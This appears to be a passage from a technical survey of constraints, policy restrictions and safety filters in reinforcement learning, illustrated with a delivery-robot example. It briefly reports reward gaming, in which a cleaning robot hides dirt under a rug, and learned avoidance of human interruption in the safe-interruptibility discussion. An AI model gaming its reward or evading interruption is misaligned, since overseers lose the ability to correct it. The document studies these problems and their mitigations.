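Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, sorted the rewards and constraints for a four-legged robot by purpose. Some define the task, some keep the robot safe and help the policy transfer from simulation to the real robot, and others give it a natural style of walking. The safety constraints forbid knee and body collisions and limit joint torque and the force of each foot on the ground. The style constraints include limits on hip angles and the number of feet on the ground. On rough terrain, the style constraints switch off so that the robot can adapt its gait, while the safety constraints stay on.

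During training, violating a constraint reduced all the reward the robot could still earn, by up to 100% for hard constraints and by at most 5% to 25% for soft ones. The constraints on collisions and foot forces were hard, and all the others were soft, including the torque limits that protect the motors. In simulation, the trained policy exceeded a torque limit 0.5% of the time. When the researchers made every constraint hard, the robot earned no reward. Exceeding the torque limits does no damage in simulation, but on a real robot it could wear out the motors early in training.

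A constraint can also stop an agent from cheating. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, simulated a cleaning robot whose sensor could not distinguish removed dirt from dirt under a rug. Trained on the sensor's signal alone, the robot covered two of the four patches of dirt and removed none. Osei then added a constraint on covering dirt and on still carrying it at the end, and the robot covered none and removed two. But this robot had also learned from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version that gradually lost the demonstrations, performance fell back towards that of the first robot, so the constraint alone doesn't explain the improvement.

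| Rule | What a violation means |
|---|---|
| Look at the marker 90% of the time (Roy and colleagues) | The character doesn't behave as designed |
| Finish in the target pose (Ishihara and colleagues) | The task is unfinished |
| Keep hip joints below 2 radians per second (Ishihara and colleagues) | The robot may cause damage or injury |
| Limit the force of each foot (Chane-Sane and colleagues) | The robot may damage itself |
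| Limit hip angles on flat ground (Chane-Sane and colleagues) | The gait looks unnatural |
| Do not cover dirt (Osei) | The robot has cheated |

### Why these are not learning-speed restrictions

The rules for the marker, the final pose and the gait do not protect anyone, but they are not policy restrictions either. A designer with unlimited training time would not need a policy restriction, because the agent would find the best policy without it, but would still want the character to look at the marker. If looking away earned a higher reward, the designer would have a reason to keep the rule, because the reward does not include everything the designer wants.

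These rules can also slow learning. The unconstrained character improved very quickly at its task while breaking all five rules. In his later doctoral thesis, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Roy (2024) acknowledges that constraints lengthen training because the algorithm has to adjust their weights. He argues that they still save time overall because the designer needs fewer attempts to get the behaviour right. This saves design work, whereas a policy restriction is meant to reduce the experience the agent needs.

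Switching off a rule doesn't necessarily make it a policy restriction. Chane-Sane and colleagues keep their style rules on flat ground, where they can specify a good gait, but drop them on rough ground, where it is hard to say in advance what a good gait looks like.

Other cases are harder to classify. In *Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees*, Rietz, Kartašev and colleagues (2026) stop a warehouse robot from undoing completed steps, as it would if it dropped an item before delivering it. They borrow a technique that engineers traditionally use to identify safe states, but say they use it to protect progress. Their rules make learning more efficient, as a policy restriction should, but also stay in force after training so that the separately trained parts of the robot's program work together. If putting an item down were sometimes the fastest way to finish, the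 designer would have good reason to relax the rule.

### Is one term enough?

All of these rules can reasonably be called constraints. The Lagrangian update needs only a cost and a limit, so an improvement developed for game characters can also help a robot stay within a force limit. Work on legged robots uses constraints both for safety and to specify behaviour. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023) describes training controllers for several legged robots with more than ten constraints, and *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025) credits constraints with improving safety and simplifying reward design. Roy recommends constraints as the default way to specify what an agent should do.

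The shared term becomes a problem when the agent cannot yet meet every rule, because the algorithm must then prioritise some violations over others. Suppose a robot trains with Roy and colleagues' normalised weights, and the reward, a force limit and a gait rule each start with a weight of 1/3. If the gait rule proves hard to learn and its z rises by 2, its weight grows to 0.79 and the force limit's weight drops to 0.11. The force limit regains weight only after the robot has broken it often enough for its own z to rise. A designer who knows that the force limit protects people and the gait rule concerns appearance can prevent this, for example by enforcing the force limit separately. The algorithm can't make that distinction, because it receives each rule only as a cost and a budget.

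In the same thesis, Roy writes that objectives differ in kind as well as in weight, and contrasts "be on time", which allows some tolerance, with "do not kill". Both can be written as cost budgets, but a designer who treats them alike could end up with an agent that accepts deaths in order to be on time.

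## Policy restrictions offered as hints for faster learning

When a policy restriction is meant only to speed up training, a designer can offer it without being sure it is right, as long as the algorithm can drop it later. Mu and colleagues built Constraint Sampling Reinforcement Learning (CSRL) on this idea. The designer supplies several restrictions that might help, and the algorithm learns during training which to follow.

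The method began with recommendation systems. *Constraint Sampling Reinforcement Learning for Recommendation Systems* (Mu, Theocharous and Arbour, 2020) points out that these systems perform poorly early in training, so faster learning would spare some users a bad experience. Research on what users want could help, but it rarely translates into a single rule. If people value variety, for example, a rule could require three different categories or four, over the last five recommendations or the last ten. The wrong choice can greatly reduce reward.

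The 2020 abstract uses the term "constraints" for these rules. Mu and colleagues added the term "policy restrictions" in the 2022 version, but the title, the algorithm's name and much of the text still use "constraint", and the formal definition is headed "Constraint/Restriction". A footnote contrasts the definition with the CMDP in form but not in purpose.

### One learner for each restriction

Each restriction C_k is an allowed-action set, and the policies that obey it form the restricted policy set Π_k. Mu and colleagues call C_k more restricted than C_j if C_j allows everything that C_k allows. For example, "show exactly two genres" is more restricted than "show at least two genres", and both are more restricted than having no rule. The designer can describe the allowed actions instead of listing them by hand. For example, a teacher can ask for practice problems with at most one new skill,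 and a program can work out which problems qualify.

CSRL creates a separate learner for each restriction and usually adds an unrestricted one. Each learner uses the same basic learning algorithm but can only choose actions that its own restriction allows. An episode, meaning one complete run of the task, then has four steps:

1. The algorithm selects a learner.
2. That learner controls the agent for the whole episode.
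3. All the learners receive the data and can update from it.
4. The algorithm decides whether to eliminate the learner it has just used.

To select a learner, CSRL uses an upper confidence bound, a standard way of choosing between options with uncertain payoffs. In the experiments, it picked the learner k with the highest value of

μ_k + c √(log h / n_k),

where μ_k is the learner's average return so far, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, h is the number of the episode, n_k is how often the algorithm has used the learner, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for learners that have had few chances. At episode 100 with c = 1, a learner with 4 uses gets a bonus of about 1.07, and one with 64 uses gets about 0.27. A learner with poor results therefore gets further trials, but fewer and fewer of them. The formula normally assumes that each option has a fixed average payoff, whereas these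 learners improve with practice, so the result is not a true confidence bound.

Sharing data reduces the experience needed to run several learners at once. If the delivery robot's unrestricted learner takes the long route, a learner with the rule "no shortcut" can also learn from that trip. In the neural-network versions of CSRL, each learner updates only from actions that its own restriction allows, so the "no shortcut" learner would not learn from trips through the courtyard.

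CSRL eliminates a learner when three conditions hold:

- The learner has settled, meaning that its value estimates have changed very little over its recent uses (20 in the experiments).
- A less restricted learner is still active.
- Some active learner has a higher average return.

The second condition protects against mistakes. Suppose the algorithm wrongly eliminates the rule "exactly two genres." The learner for "at least two genres" can still find every policy that the eliminated rule allowed, so the mistake can slow learning but can't remove the best policy. For the same reason, CSRL eliminates a learner only if it has a less restricted alternative. If every restriction is misspecified, the agent can find the best policy only if the designer included the unrestricted learner, which the method permits but does not require.

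### A weak guarantee

Mu and colleagues prove that in the long run CSRL selects at least one of the best learners more often than any learner whose restriction excludes the best policy. The theorem assumes that every learner eventually settles, and that every learner whose restriction allows the best policy ends up with that policy's return. Neural-network learners aren't generally guaranteed to do this. The selection bonus must also have the form z(h)/n^η, with η between 0 and 1/2, where z(h) never decreases and z(h)^(1/η) grows more slowly than h.

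"Best" here means the best policy that any of the candidate learners reaches. If the robot's only candidates were "no shortcut" and "long route only", the long route would count as best under the theorem, although the shortcut earns 2 points more. "More often" is also a weak guarantee, because it only means more often than each other learner. If the agent used each of ten bad learners in 9% of episodes and one good learner in 10%, the guarantee would hold, but the agent would still follow a bad restriction 90% of the time.

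The theorem excludes η = 1/2, the value used for the bonus in the experiments, although Mu and colleagues write that this bonus meets the theorem's conditions. The discrepancy is probably harmless, because their proof never uses the upper limit on η.

The theorem does not address the speed of learning. In an appendix, Mu and colleagues bound the reward that the method can lose when the basic algorithm is UCRL, which has known guarantees, and the learners share no data. Choosing between restrictions adds a loss of up to the order of h^0.525 after h episodes, while they estimate that the unrestricted learner alone loses on the order of log h. In the worst case, the hints could therefore lose more reward than they save. The evidence that the hints help comes from experiments.

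### Four tests

Mu and colleagues tested CSRL on four simulated tasks. The restriction counts below exclude the unrestricted option, which was a candidate in every task.

| Task | Actions | Restrictions | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film recommendation | 5 genres | 12 rules about variety | 200 |
| Teaching | 51 algebra problems | 13 prerequisite graphs | 20 |
| HIV treatment | 4 treatments | 6 rules from other patient groups | 20 |
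| Lunar lander | 4 engine commands | 9 rules from simulated pilots | 40 |

In the film task, the simulator used 100,000 real ratings. Some rules required at least a certain number of different genres among the last four films and the next one, while others required an exact number. The tightest rules also banned the one or two least popular genres.

The teaching task used a model of student learning trained on data from 3,274 students. The agent earned a point whenever the student's predicted mastery of a problem first passed 85%. Each restriction was a graph showing which problems a student should master before others, and the agent could set only problems whose prerequisites the student had mastered. The graphs had 8 to 100 links, because Mu and colleagues did not know how detailed a useful graph should be.

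In lunar lander, a standard test task, the agent fires engines to land a craft. Mu and colleagues trained "pilots" of varying skill. Each restriction limited the agent to the actions that one pilot, or either of two pilots, would take.

They compared CSRL with an unrestricted learner and with SSBAS, an earlier method by Laroche and Féraud that selects between learners in a similar way but never eliminates any. The table shows the number of episodes each alternative needed to reach 90% or 97% of the highest return observed, as a multiple of the number CSRL needed.

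| Task | SSBAS, 90% | Unrestricted, 90% | SSBAS, 97% | Unrestricted, 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film recommendation | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Teaching | 3.0 | over 20 | 4.5 | over 20 |
| HIV treatment | 27 | 5.5 | over 20 | 15.3 |
| Lunar lander | 5.2 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 1.6 |

CSRL learned faster than the unrestricted learner on every task, though the gain on films was small. The results for SSBAS show that a set of hints can be worse than no hints if the algorithm keeps returning to the bad ones instead of eliminating them. SSBAS took almost five times as many episodes as the unrestricted learner to reach the 90% level on HIV treatment, and almost twice as many on lunar lander.

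A learner given the best single restriction in advance was faster still, reaching 90% on the teaching task in 360 episodes, compared with 790 for CSRL and about 16,000 for the unrestricted learner. Guessing the restriction is risky, however, because a learner that always followed the tightest prerequisite graph also settled quickly, but at a much lower return. Mu and colleagues found that CSRL did better with a set of five graphs that included the best one than with the full set of 13, and worse with a set of five that left it out. Adding hints therefore makes it more likely that a good one is included, but gives the algorithm more to sort through.

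CSRL worked fairly well even with poor settings. On lunar lander, tripling the bonus slowed SSBAS badly but did little harm to CSRL, because eliminating learners cut short the extra trials. On the teaching task, loosening the threshold for "settled" fivefold even sped up learning. However, with a threshold 40 times stricter, CSRL eliminated learners so slowly that it performed almost like SSBAS.

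However, the restrictions may not account for all of the speed-up. On the teaching task, the restricted learners multiplied their share of random actions by 0.999 after each update, and the unrestricted learner by 0.99999. Random exploration therefore halved after about 700 updates for the restricted learners and 69,000 for the unrestricted one. The HIV task had a similar difference. A learner with fewer actions needs less exploration, so the choice is reasonable, but the experiments don't show how much an unrestricted learner would have gained from exploring less.

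### What the HIV restrictions were for

In the HIV test, Mu and colleagues derived the "constraints" on treatment from policies learned on three other groups of simulated patients, not from medical safety requirements. For each group, one rule allowed only the best treatment in each state and another allowed the best two. Using these rules means guessing that the new patients will respond like the earlier ones. If they respond differently, following the rule could make them worse off.

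The reward favoured a healthy patient state and penalised the use of drugs. The unrestricted learner could try any treatment at any point, including at random. In a clinic, the designer would need separate safety constraints, such as dose limits, for every learner.

The description of the results is also confusing. Mu and colleagues write in the main text that all the HIV restrictions were suboptimal and that the unrestricted option was best. Yet in their appendix, the best restriction reaches 97% of the highest return after zero training episodes, while the unrestricted learner needs about 1,600 episodes to reach 90% and about 11,000 to reach 97%. Zero is plausible if the restriction allows only one treatment per state, which leaves nothing to learn. Such a restriction could also be slightly suboptimal and still reach 97%, so the two statements don't strictly contradict each other. But the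 appendix describes two further HIV settings, and Mu and colleagues built one of them, HIV3, so that every restriction would be suboptimal. The sentence in the main text is probably about HIV3, and the speed-up table is probably about a setting with at least one very good restriction.

Two other entries are inconsistent. At the 97% level, the raw episode counts give a speed-up of about 12 over the unrestricted HIV learner, not 15.3, and the count for that learner is uncertain by plus or minus 9,700 episodes. For lunar lander, the appendix lists 620 episodes for SSBAS to reach 97% but 3,011 to reach 90%, which is impossible. The speed-up of 3.4 implies that reaching 97% took about 4,500 episodes. Neither error changes which method was faster, but the exact ratios deserve little weight.

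### Swapping the two kinds of rule

Including a safety constraint among CSRL's hints would be dangerous. Suppose the delivery robot's designer enters two candidates, one learner restricted by a "no shortcut" rule meant to protect pedestrians and one unrestricted learner. The restricted learner takes the long route and earns 8 per trip, while the unrestricted one finds the shortcut and earns 10. Dividing by 10 scales these returns to 0.8 and 1.

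If both learners already take their best routes and c = 1, the selection formula uses the restricted learner for the 20th time at about trip 77. By then the restricted learner has settled and an active, less restricted learner earns more reward, so CSRL eliminates the rule. The robot has made nearly 60 trips through the courtyard by that point, with about three expected collisions, and it takes the shortcut on every later trip.

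The algorithm has worked as Mu and colleagues designed it to. It treats a lower return as evidence against a rule, which is sensible only when the reward covers everything that matters, but the robot's reward does not account for collisions.

The opposite mistake is to enforce a hint as if it were a safety constraint. Mu and colleagues observe that most work on constrained reinforcement learning considers a single constraint that always applies. In the earlier example, the designer bans the shortcut as a dead end. If nobody ever walks through the courtyard, a method that always enforces the ban keeps the robot on the long route forever, giving up 2,000 points per 1,000 trips. The robot can't discover the error because it never enters the courtyard.

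| Reason for banning the shortcut | If CSRL treats it as a hint | If the algorithm always enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| People cross the courtyard | Reward 10, about 50 collisions per 1,000 trips | Reward 8, no collisions |
| The designer thinks it is a dead end, and nobody walks there | Reward 10, no collisions | Reward 8, no collisions |

With a Lagrangian method, the designer could at least see how much the ban lowers the robot's score. If each use of the shortcut has a cost of 1 and the budget is zero, the multiplier λ has to reach at least 2 before the robot stops taking it, which shows that the ban lowers the score by 2 points per trip. The designer would still have to know why the ban exists to judge whether that is too much.

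*Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (Stappert, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when an algorithm can't drop a hint. It turns managers' rules of thumb into action masks that stay in force throughout. In one task, an agent ordered stock for a warehouse. A well-known rule is to order enough to bring current stock plus outstanding deliveries up to a fixed level. One mask allowed only orders close to this amount, and another allowed only orders at least as large. The table shows the average cost of running the warehouse.

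| Cost per lost sale | Delivery time | No mask | Close to the rule | At least the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed | 2.112 | 2.186 | 2.198 |
| 1 | Random | 3.266 | 3.560 | 3.791 |
| 4 | Fixed | 5.330 | 5.058 | 5.155 |
| 4 | Random | 8.311 | 7.933 | 8.105 |

The rule of thumb approaches the best policy as lost sales become more expensive. The same masks raised costs by between 4% and 16% when lost sales were cheap, and lowered costs by between 2% and 5% when lost sales were more expensive. The rule isn't exactly optimal in the second case either, but it helped because the unmasked agent had not found anything better after a million training steps. Even a misspecified restriction can be useful if training has to stop early.

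A hint can also determine whether an agent learns a task at all. In another of their tests, an agent could switch off a company's air conditioning three times a day to keep electricity use below a limit, and found out only at the end of the day whether it had succeeded. It failed in every evaluation without a mask. With a mask that allowed switching off only when the forecast was high enough, it succeeded in every evaluation with perfect forecasts and in 34% with the least accurate ones.

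Stappert and colleagues call for masks that adjust as the agent learns, which CSRL already does in a simple way by moving between restrictions. They also write that, to the best of their knowledge, researchers had used action masks only to exclude invalid actions. Mu and colleagues had limited actions based on human advice several years earlier, but they called the limits constraints and restrictions, and related work is easy to miss when the same technique has several names.

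Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) describe the same trade-off in *Alignment by Socialization*, using a more abstract model in which an agent must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. The agent starts with a prior belief about how often its environment rewards each choice and updates it from experience. If the prior counts as 1,000 observations in favour of the rule, 100 observations against it raise the probability of breaking the rule to only about 9%. A strict prohibition amounts to an infinitely strong prior, which no amount of experience can change. Later training therefore can't undo the rule, but the agent also can't correct it if it turns out to be mistaken. Brennan and colleagues conclude that whether to use a strict prohibition should depend on how harmful a violation is and how confidently the designer can specify the right conduct in advance.

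A designer who has both kinds of rule can use CSRL safely by applying the safety constraint to every learner. If S(s) is the set of safe actions in state s, learner k may choose only actions in both C_k(s) and S(s). The robot's least restricted learner could then take the long route or wander, and a second learner could test the hint "no wandering". Even if CSRL dropped the hint, no learner could take the shortcut. The designer has to check that each learner has at least one allowed action in every state, since a hint such as "always take the shortcut" would leave none.

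### Other ways to test a hint

A hint doesn't have to ban anything. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, study extra rewards that guide an agent towards behaviour the designer expects to work. A bonus for walking like a human, for instance, can help a robot learn to walk but may stop it from finding a faster gait. Their method, HEPO, trains one policy π_H on the extra rewards alone and a second policy π on

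maximise J(π) + H(π) subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H),

where J is the return on the actual task and H is the return from the extra rewards. The "constraint" is a minimum level of task performance, so it has nothing to do with safety, and it doesn't restrict actions either. HEPO enforces it with a Lagrange multiplier that gives the task more weight whenever π does worse than π_H. In simulated robot tasks, it made better use of expert-designed rewards than PPO. It could also reach expert-level performance with rewards designed by non-experts.

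Its guarantee is weaker than it may look because the minimum depends on the hint. Suppose the designer gives the robot a bonus of 3 for taking the long route. The policy π_H takes that route and earns 8 on the actual task. For π, the long route is worth 8 + 3 = 11 and the shortcut is worth 10. The long route is worth more and meets the minimum of 8, so the constraint doesn't correct the bad hint. Lee and colleagues discuss an earlier method, EIPO, that sets the minimum with a policy trained only on the task reward. If that policy is optimal, it takes the shortcut and the minimum rises to 10, which rules out the long route. However, an agent may learn very little from the task reward alone, which is often why the designer added a hint.

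Some rules always hold but are unknown to the agent at the start. In the setting of Reboul and colleagues, one attempt settles whether an action is permitted, so the agent never has a reason to repeat a known violation or drop a rule it has found. An invalid action ends the episode. Their first algorithm assumes that untested actions are valid and follows the most promising plan. If d numbers describe each action in each state, the algorithm wastes at most d episodes, because every failure also provides information about similar actions.

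An optimistic agent can still lose a lot of reward while learning the rules. In one example, the agent can test actions at the start of an episode, where a failure forfeits the whole reward, or at the end of a safe route, where a failure loses only a point or two. The optimistic algorithm always tests at the start because any untested action might earn the maximum reward. Reboul and colleagues therefore propose a second algorithm that plans where to test. Both algorithms learn the rules by breaking them, which is acceptable when the result is a failed building design on a computer but not when it is a collision.

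Developers can also check a rule against old records before using it. *MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for language-model agents in text-based environments. In one science task, the episode can end immediately if the agent focuses on the object under test before focusing on the thermometer. A language model turns such failures into proposed rules, and a program replays each rule on recorded runs. To pass, a rule must block at least one action in 30% or more of the failed runs. It may block at most 10% of the actions in successful runs, and at most 15% of the actions that had an effect in a wider set of reasonably good runs.

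Zhao and colleagues call these last two limits "safety", although they keep the rule from blocking useful actions rather than protect people from harm. The check is still necessary. When the language model saw only failed runs in an early shopping experiment, its proposed rule wrongly blocked 61.4% of the successful runs. Enforcing the final rules reduced the share of episodes with a violation from 70% to zero on the science tasks and from 40% to 1% on the shopping tasks, and scores rose on both. Giving the agent the same lessons as text left the violation rates almost unchanged.

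Replaying old runs avoids the new trials that CSRL needs to test a rule in the environment, but it can't show the value of an action that nobody has tried. Suppose the robot's records contain only successful trips on the long route and failed trips spent wandering. The rule "long route only" passes because it blocks every failed trip and no successful one, but it also bans the better shortcut. Zhao and colleagues added a monitor that retires a rule if it proves unhelpful after four uses. Only 2 of the 23 rules for the science tasks were ever used that often, so the monitor played no part in the reported results.

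## When removing actions keeps the best policy

A policy restriction does not lower the best achievable long-run reward if at least one best policy satisfies it. CSRL tests this by trial during training, but a designer can sometimes prove it beforehand. A safety constraint may rule out every best policy.

The proof uses the optimal action value Q*(s, a), which is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. For the delivery robot's single choice, it is the reward for that action. The best actions in a state are those with the highest Q*, and a restriction keeps a best policy if C(s) contains a best action in every state. A designer who knew Q* exactly would not need to train the agent, so the practical question is how much the designer can prove from a rough estimate.

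### Pruning with rough estimates

Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, assume an adviser whose estimates Q_H(s, a) are all within β of Q*(s, a). Their rule keeps an action only if

Q_H(s, a) ≥ max_b Q_H(s, b) − 2β.

This never removes a best action. Let a* be a best action in state s, and let b be the action that the adviser rates highest. Then

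Q_H(s, a*) ≥ Q*(s, a*) − β ≥ Q*(s, b) − β ≥ Q_H(s, b) − 2β.

The first and last steps use the limit on the adviser's error, and the middle step holds because a* is at least as good as b. So a* passes the test. For any other action a that passes,

Q*(s, a) ≥ Q_H(s, a) − β ≥ Q_H(s, b) − 3β ≥ Q_H(s, a*) − 3β ≥ Q*(s, a*) − 4β.

The rule therefore removes every action that is more than 4β below the best. A suboptimal action within 4β of the best may be kept or removed, depending on the adviser's errors.

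Suppose β = 1 and the adviser gives the robot's three actions estimates of 9, 9 and 1. An action then needs an estimate of at least 7 to stay.

| Action | True value | Estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 10 | 9 | Stays |
| Long route | 8 | 9 | Stays |
| Wander | 0 | 1 | Goes |

The rule removes wandering but keeps the dangerous shortcut, because it compares only rewards and the robot's reward doesn't account for collisions. With a more accurate adviser, one with β below 0.5, the long route would score more than 4β below the shortcut, so the rule would remove the safe route and leave only the dangerous one.

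A collision penalty above 40 would make the long route the best action. But with β = 1, the rule is certain to remove the shortcut only if the shortcut's value falls below 4, which requires a penalty above 120.

The proof also fails if the designer underestimates β. A designer who thinks the courtyard is a dead end might estimate the three values as 0, 8 and 0, and the first estimate is wrong by 10. With β = 10, the threshold would be −12 and the rule would remove nothing. But if the designer believes β is 1, the threshold is 6 and the rule removes the best action.

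Abel and colleagues' proof limits the loss from a single choice. It doesn't establish their further claim that the agent's whole policy is never more than 4β below the best, because an agent can make a bad choice repeatedly. *How Does an Approximate Model Help in Reinforcement Learning?* (2019) includes the missing step, which is that if each choice loses at most ε(1 − γ), the total loss is at most ε. A loss of up to 4β per choice can therefore add up to 4β/(1 − γ), or 40β with a discount factor of 0.9.

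The same factor appears in a 1994 result by Singh and Yee, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) restates. If an agent's estimates of how good each state is are off by at most ε, and it always takes the action that looks best, it loses at most 2γε/(1 − γ), or 198ε when the discount factor γ is 0.99. The delivery robot makes only one choice per trip, so the 4β limit applies to it as stated.

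### Pruning without an adviser

Abel and colleagues' rule removes an action when its highest possible value, Q_H(s, a) + β, is below the lowest possible value of the adviser's favourite action. Any reliable upper and lower bounds can replace the adviser's estimates, including bounds the agent computes from its own experience. *Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Bounds for Tabular MDPs via Adaptive Multi-Step Bootstrap* (2021) uses such bounds in an algorithm that drops an action once the upper bound on the action's value is below the lower bound on the value of the state. As long as the bounds are correct, every best action remains.

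*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) applies the idea when some transition probabilities are unknown. If an action's return under the most favourable possible probabilities is still lower than the return the agent can secure from the same state under the least favourable ones, no optimal policy uses that action. *Randomization for Faster Exact Optimization of Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) computes exact solutions faster by estimating values just accurately enough to discard suboptimal actions. These methods make good policy restrictions because they provably keep the best policy, but they would not protect a pedestrian if the reward doesn't account for harm to pedestrians.

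### One program for both purposes

Abel and colleagues enforce their bans with a program that sits between the agent and the environment. If the agent picks a forbidden action, the program blocks it and returns the agent's current state with a low reward. This works with any learning algorithm, because the agent needs no information about the bans.

They used the program in one experiment on safety and one on learning speed. The safety experiment used Catcher, a video game similar to Pong, with a speed limit for the paddle. Over 16 runs, an unrestricted agent learned to avoid high speeds and after 400,000 actions did almost as well as the restricted one, but its total return over all of training was about five times worse. In the learning-speed experiment, a taxi had to deliver one passenger on a 10 × 10 grid. The program blocked attempts to drop the passenger anywhere except at the destination,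 which improved the total reward of two learning algorithms. Both experiments used hand-written rules, so they are not evidence about the 2β test.

Abel and colleagues write that their method prevents catastrophes while preserving the optimal policy. This is plausible in Catcher because they had changed the game to give a large negative reward for speeding. An agent that maximised reward would avoid speeding anyway, so the ban didn't reduce the reward it could earn. The delivery robot isn't penalised for taking its shortcut, so banning the shortcut lowers the reward it can earn.

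### Bans that depend on the path

*Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (Chen, 2023) looks for rules that restrict what an agent does during training without changing what it finally learns. Its literature review divides methods that use outside knowledge into two groups. The first, which includes teachers, imitation and extra rewards, aims for faster convergence. The second, which includes safe reinforcement learning and shields, aims to meet requirements, and speed is secondary. Chen places Abel and colleagues in the first group, although one of their two experiments was about preventing catastrophes.

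Chen's objection to most methods of both kinds is that they use fixed bans, which block an action on every visit to a state. This can be a problem for Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) for every state and action. After each step, it moves the entry for the action just taken towards

r + γ max_b Q(s′, b),

where r is the reward and s′ is the next state. The table converges to Q* if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rate shrinks suitably. Chen calls the underlying requirement *persistent exploration*: every action in every state must keep a non-zero chance of a visit. A fixed ban violates it, since the entry for a blocked action never changes from its starting value. If that action was the best one, the agent can't find out.

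Chen's alternative is a supervisor whose decisions depend on the sequence of actions since the start of the episode. It may block an action when the agent reaches a state by one path and allow the same action when the agent reaches that state by another.

Chen illustrates this with a 4 × 4 grid on which the agent can move up, right, down or left. A move into a wall leaves it where it is. The first rule forbids two right moves in a row. An agent that starts in the top left corner and moves right can't immediately move right again, but it can reach the same square by going down, right and up, and then move right. So every move is still possible in every square, depending on how the agent got there.

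The second rule allows a right move only immediately after two up moves. An agent that has just moved up twice can't be in either of the two lowest rows, so it can never move right from those rows. Chen later uses a simpler rule with the same defect. It allows a right move only immediately after a down move, and no down move ends in the top row, so the agent can never move right from the top row.

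Chen calls a supervisor optimality-preserving if the agent still has a non-zero chance of taking each action in each non-goal state. Chen's main theorem is that this holds if and only if, for every non-goal state s and every action a, some permitted sequence of actions leads from the start to s and is still permitted when a follows it.

To check the condition, Chen represents the rule as a small machine that stores only the information about the past that the rule depends on. For the first rule, it records whether the last move was to the right. Combining this machine with a map of the grid shows which moves the supervisor allows for each combination of square and stored information. The condition holds if every move is possible in at least one of these combinations.

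The check requires a known, deterministic environment, because the designer has to predict where each sequence of actions leads. If the robot's wheels sometimes slip, the sequence down, right, up may end on a different square. The supervisor only tracks actions, so it can run without a map, but the designer needs one to tell in advance whether the supervisor meets the condition. Chen also assumes that the supervisor can block any action, and suggests using probabilistic models to extend the result to uncertain environments.

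### Visiting every action and keeping the best route

Meeting Chen's definition is not the same as keeping a best policy. If the goal is in the bottom right corner, as in Chen's later examples, and every move subtracts 1 point, the best route takes six moves.

| Rule | Every move possible in every square? | Shortest permitted route |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 6 moves |
| No two right moves in a row | Yes | 6 moves |
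| Right only after two up moves | No | 12 moves |
| Right only after a down move | No | 6 moves |

The last rule fails Chen's condition, yet it permits a best route: down, right, down, right, down, right. The starting values in Q-learning's table determine whether it finds a best route. If every entry starts at 0, the blocked right moves in the top row stay at 0 while every other move gets a negative value, so the top row looks better than it is. If the designer removes the supervisor after training, an agent that follows the table moves right to the corner and then keeps hitting the wall. If the entries start at −100 instead, the untried moves look bad and the agent learns a six-move route.

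A fixed ban on wandering also fails Chen's condition, although it is an ideal policy restriction for the delivery robot. It saves trials because the robot never wanders. Chen's theorem is about what the agent can eventually learn and does not guarantee that it will learn faster.

A rule can also meet Chen's condition and still forbid the best route. Suppose a corridor has four squares, with the start at the left end and the goal at the right end, and the ban on two right moves in a row applies. The agent can still try every move in every square by driving into a side wall between right moves, so Q-learning finds the best route, which is three right moves. But the agent can't follow that route while the rule is in force, and the shortest permitted route takes five moves.

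### If the rule was there for safety

Chen states that related methods look for the best policy that obeys the rule, whereas Chen's supervisor constrains exploration while the agent looks for the best policy without the rule. That is the right aim for a policy restriction. The designer can remove the supervisor after training, and the agent then takes the three-move route.

Turning the supervisor off after training can be dangerous if it enforces a safety constraint. One of Chen's examples is a wheeled robot with a faulty motor drive, which is more likely to malfunction after two right turns in a row. Suppose two right moves in a row in the corridor also make a malfunction more likely, and the reward does not include the cost of a breakdown. The supervisor prevents this sequence throughout training, but the robot still learns a policy of moving right at every step. The designer would have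 to keep the supervisor on, or train the robot to find the best route that obeys the rule.

A safety constraint can't meet Chen's condition if an action is dangerous no matter how the agent reached the state, as the courtyard shortcut is. The supervisor would have to let the robot take the shortcut on some trips, and Q-learning's guarantee requires infinitely many such trips, each with a 5% chance of hitting someone.

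*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) addresses the same conflict with human interruptions. In its example, a warehouse robot gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. When it rains, which is half the time, someone has to shut it down and bring it in, so it may learn to stay indoors. Orseau and Armstrong want the robot to learn as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, and they prove that Q-learning can do this. But interrupting the robot every time in some situation can stop it from learning the best policy, so they make interruptions random, with a probability that rises towards 1. A supervisor that blocks the shortcut with probability 0.99 would still let through about one attempt in a hundred. They also assume that the reward function is correct, which isn't true of a reward that ignores collisions.

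Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, prove a more general result. If a supervisor replaces some of the agent's actions and Q-learning updates the entry for the action carried out, the table converges to the values for the environment without the supervisor. This again requires infinitely many visits to every action in every state. They consider this useful when a supervisor overrides the agent only during training, because the agent should not learn to rely on the supervisor. Methods that judge a whole policy by its total reward instead aim for the policy that does best with the supervisor present.

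The relevant standard for a safety constraint is the best safe policy, which earns the delivery robot 8 rather than 10. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent can reach this standard with a safety filter, which replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. The filter must block every action that could make a future failure unavoidable and allow all others. An overcautious filter might block the best safe policy.

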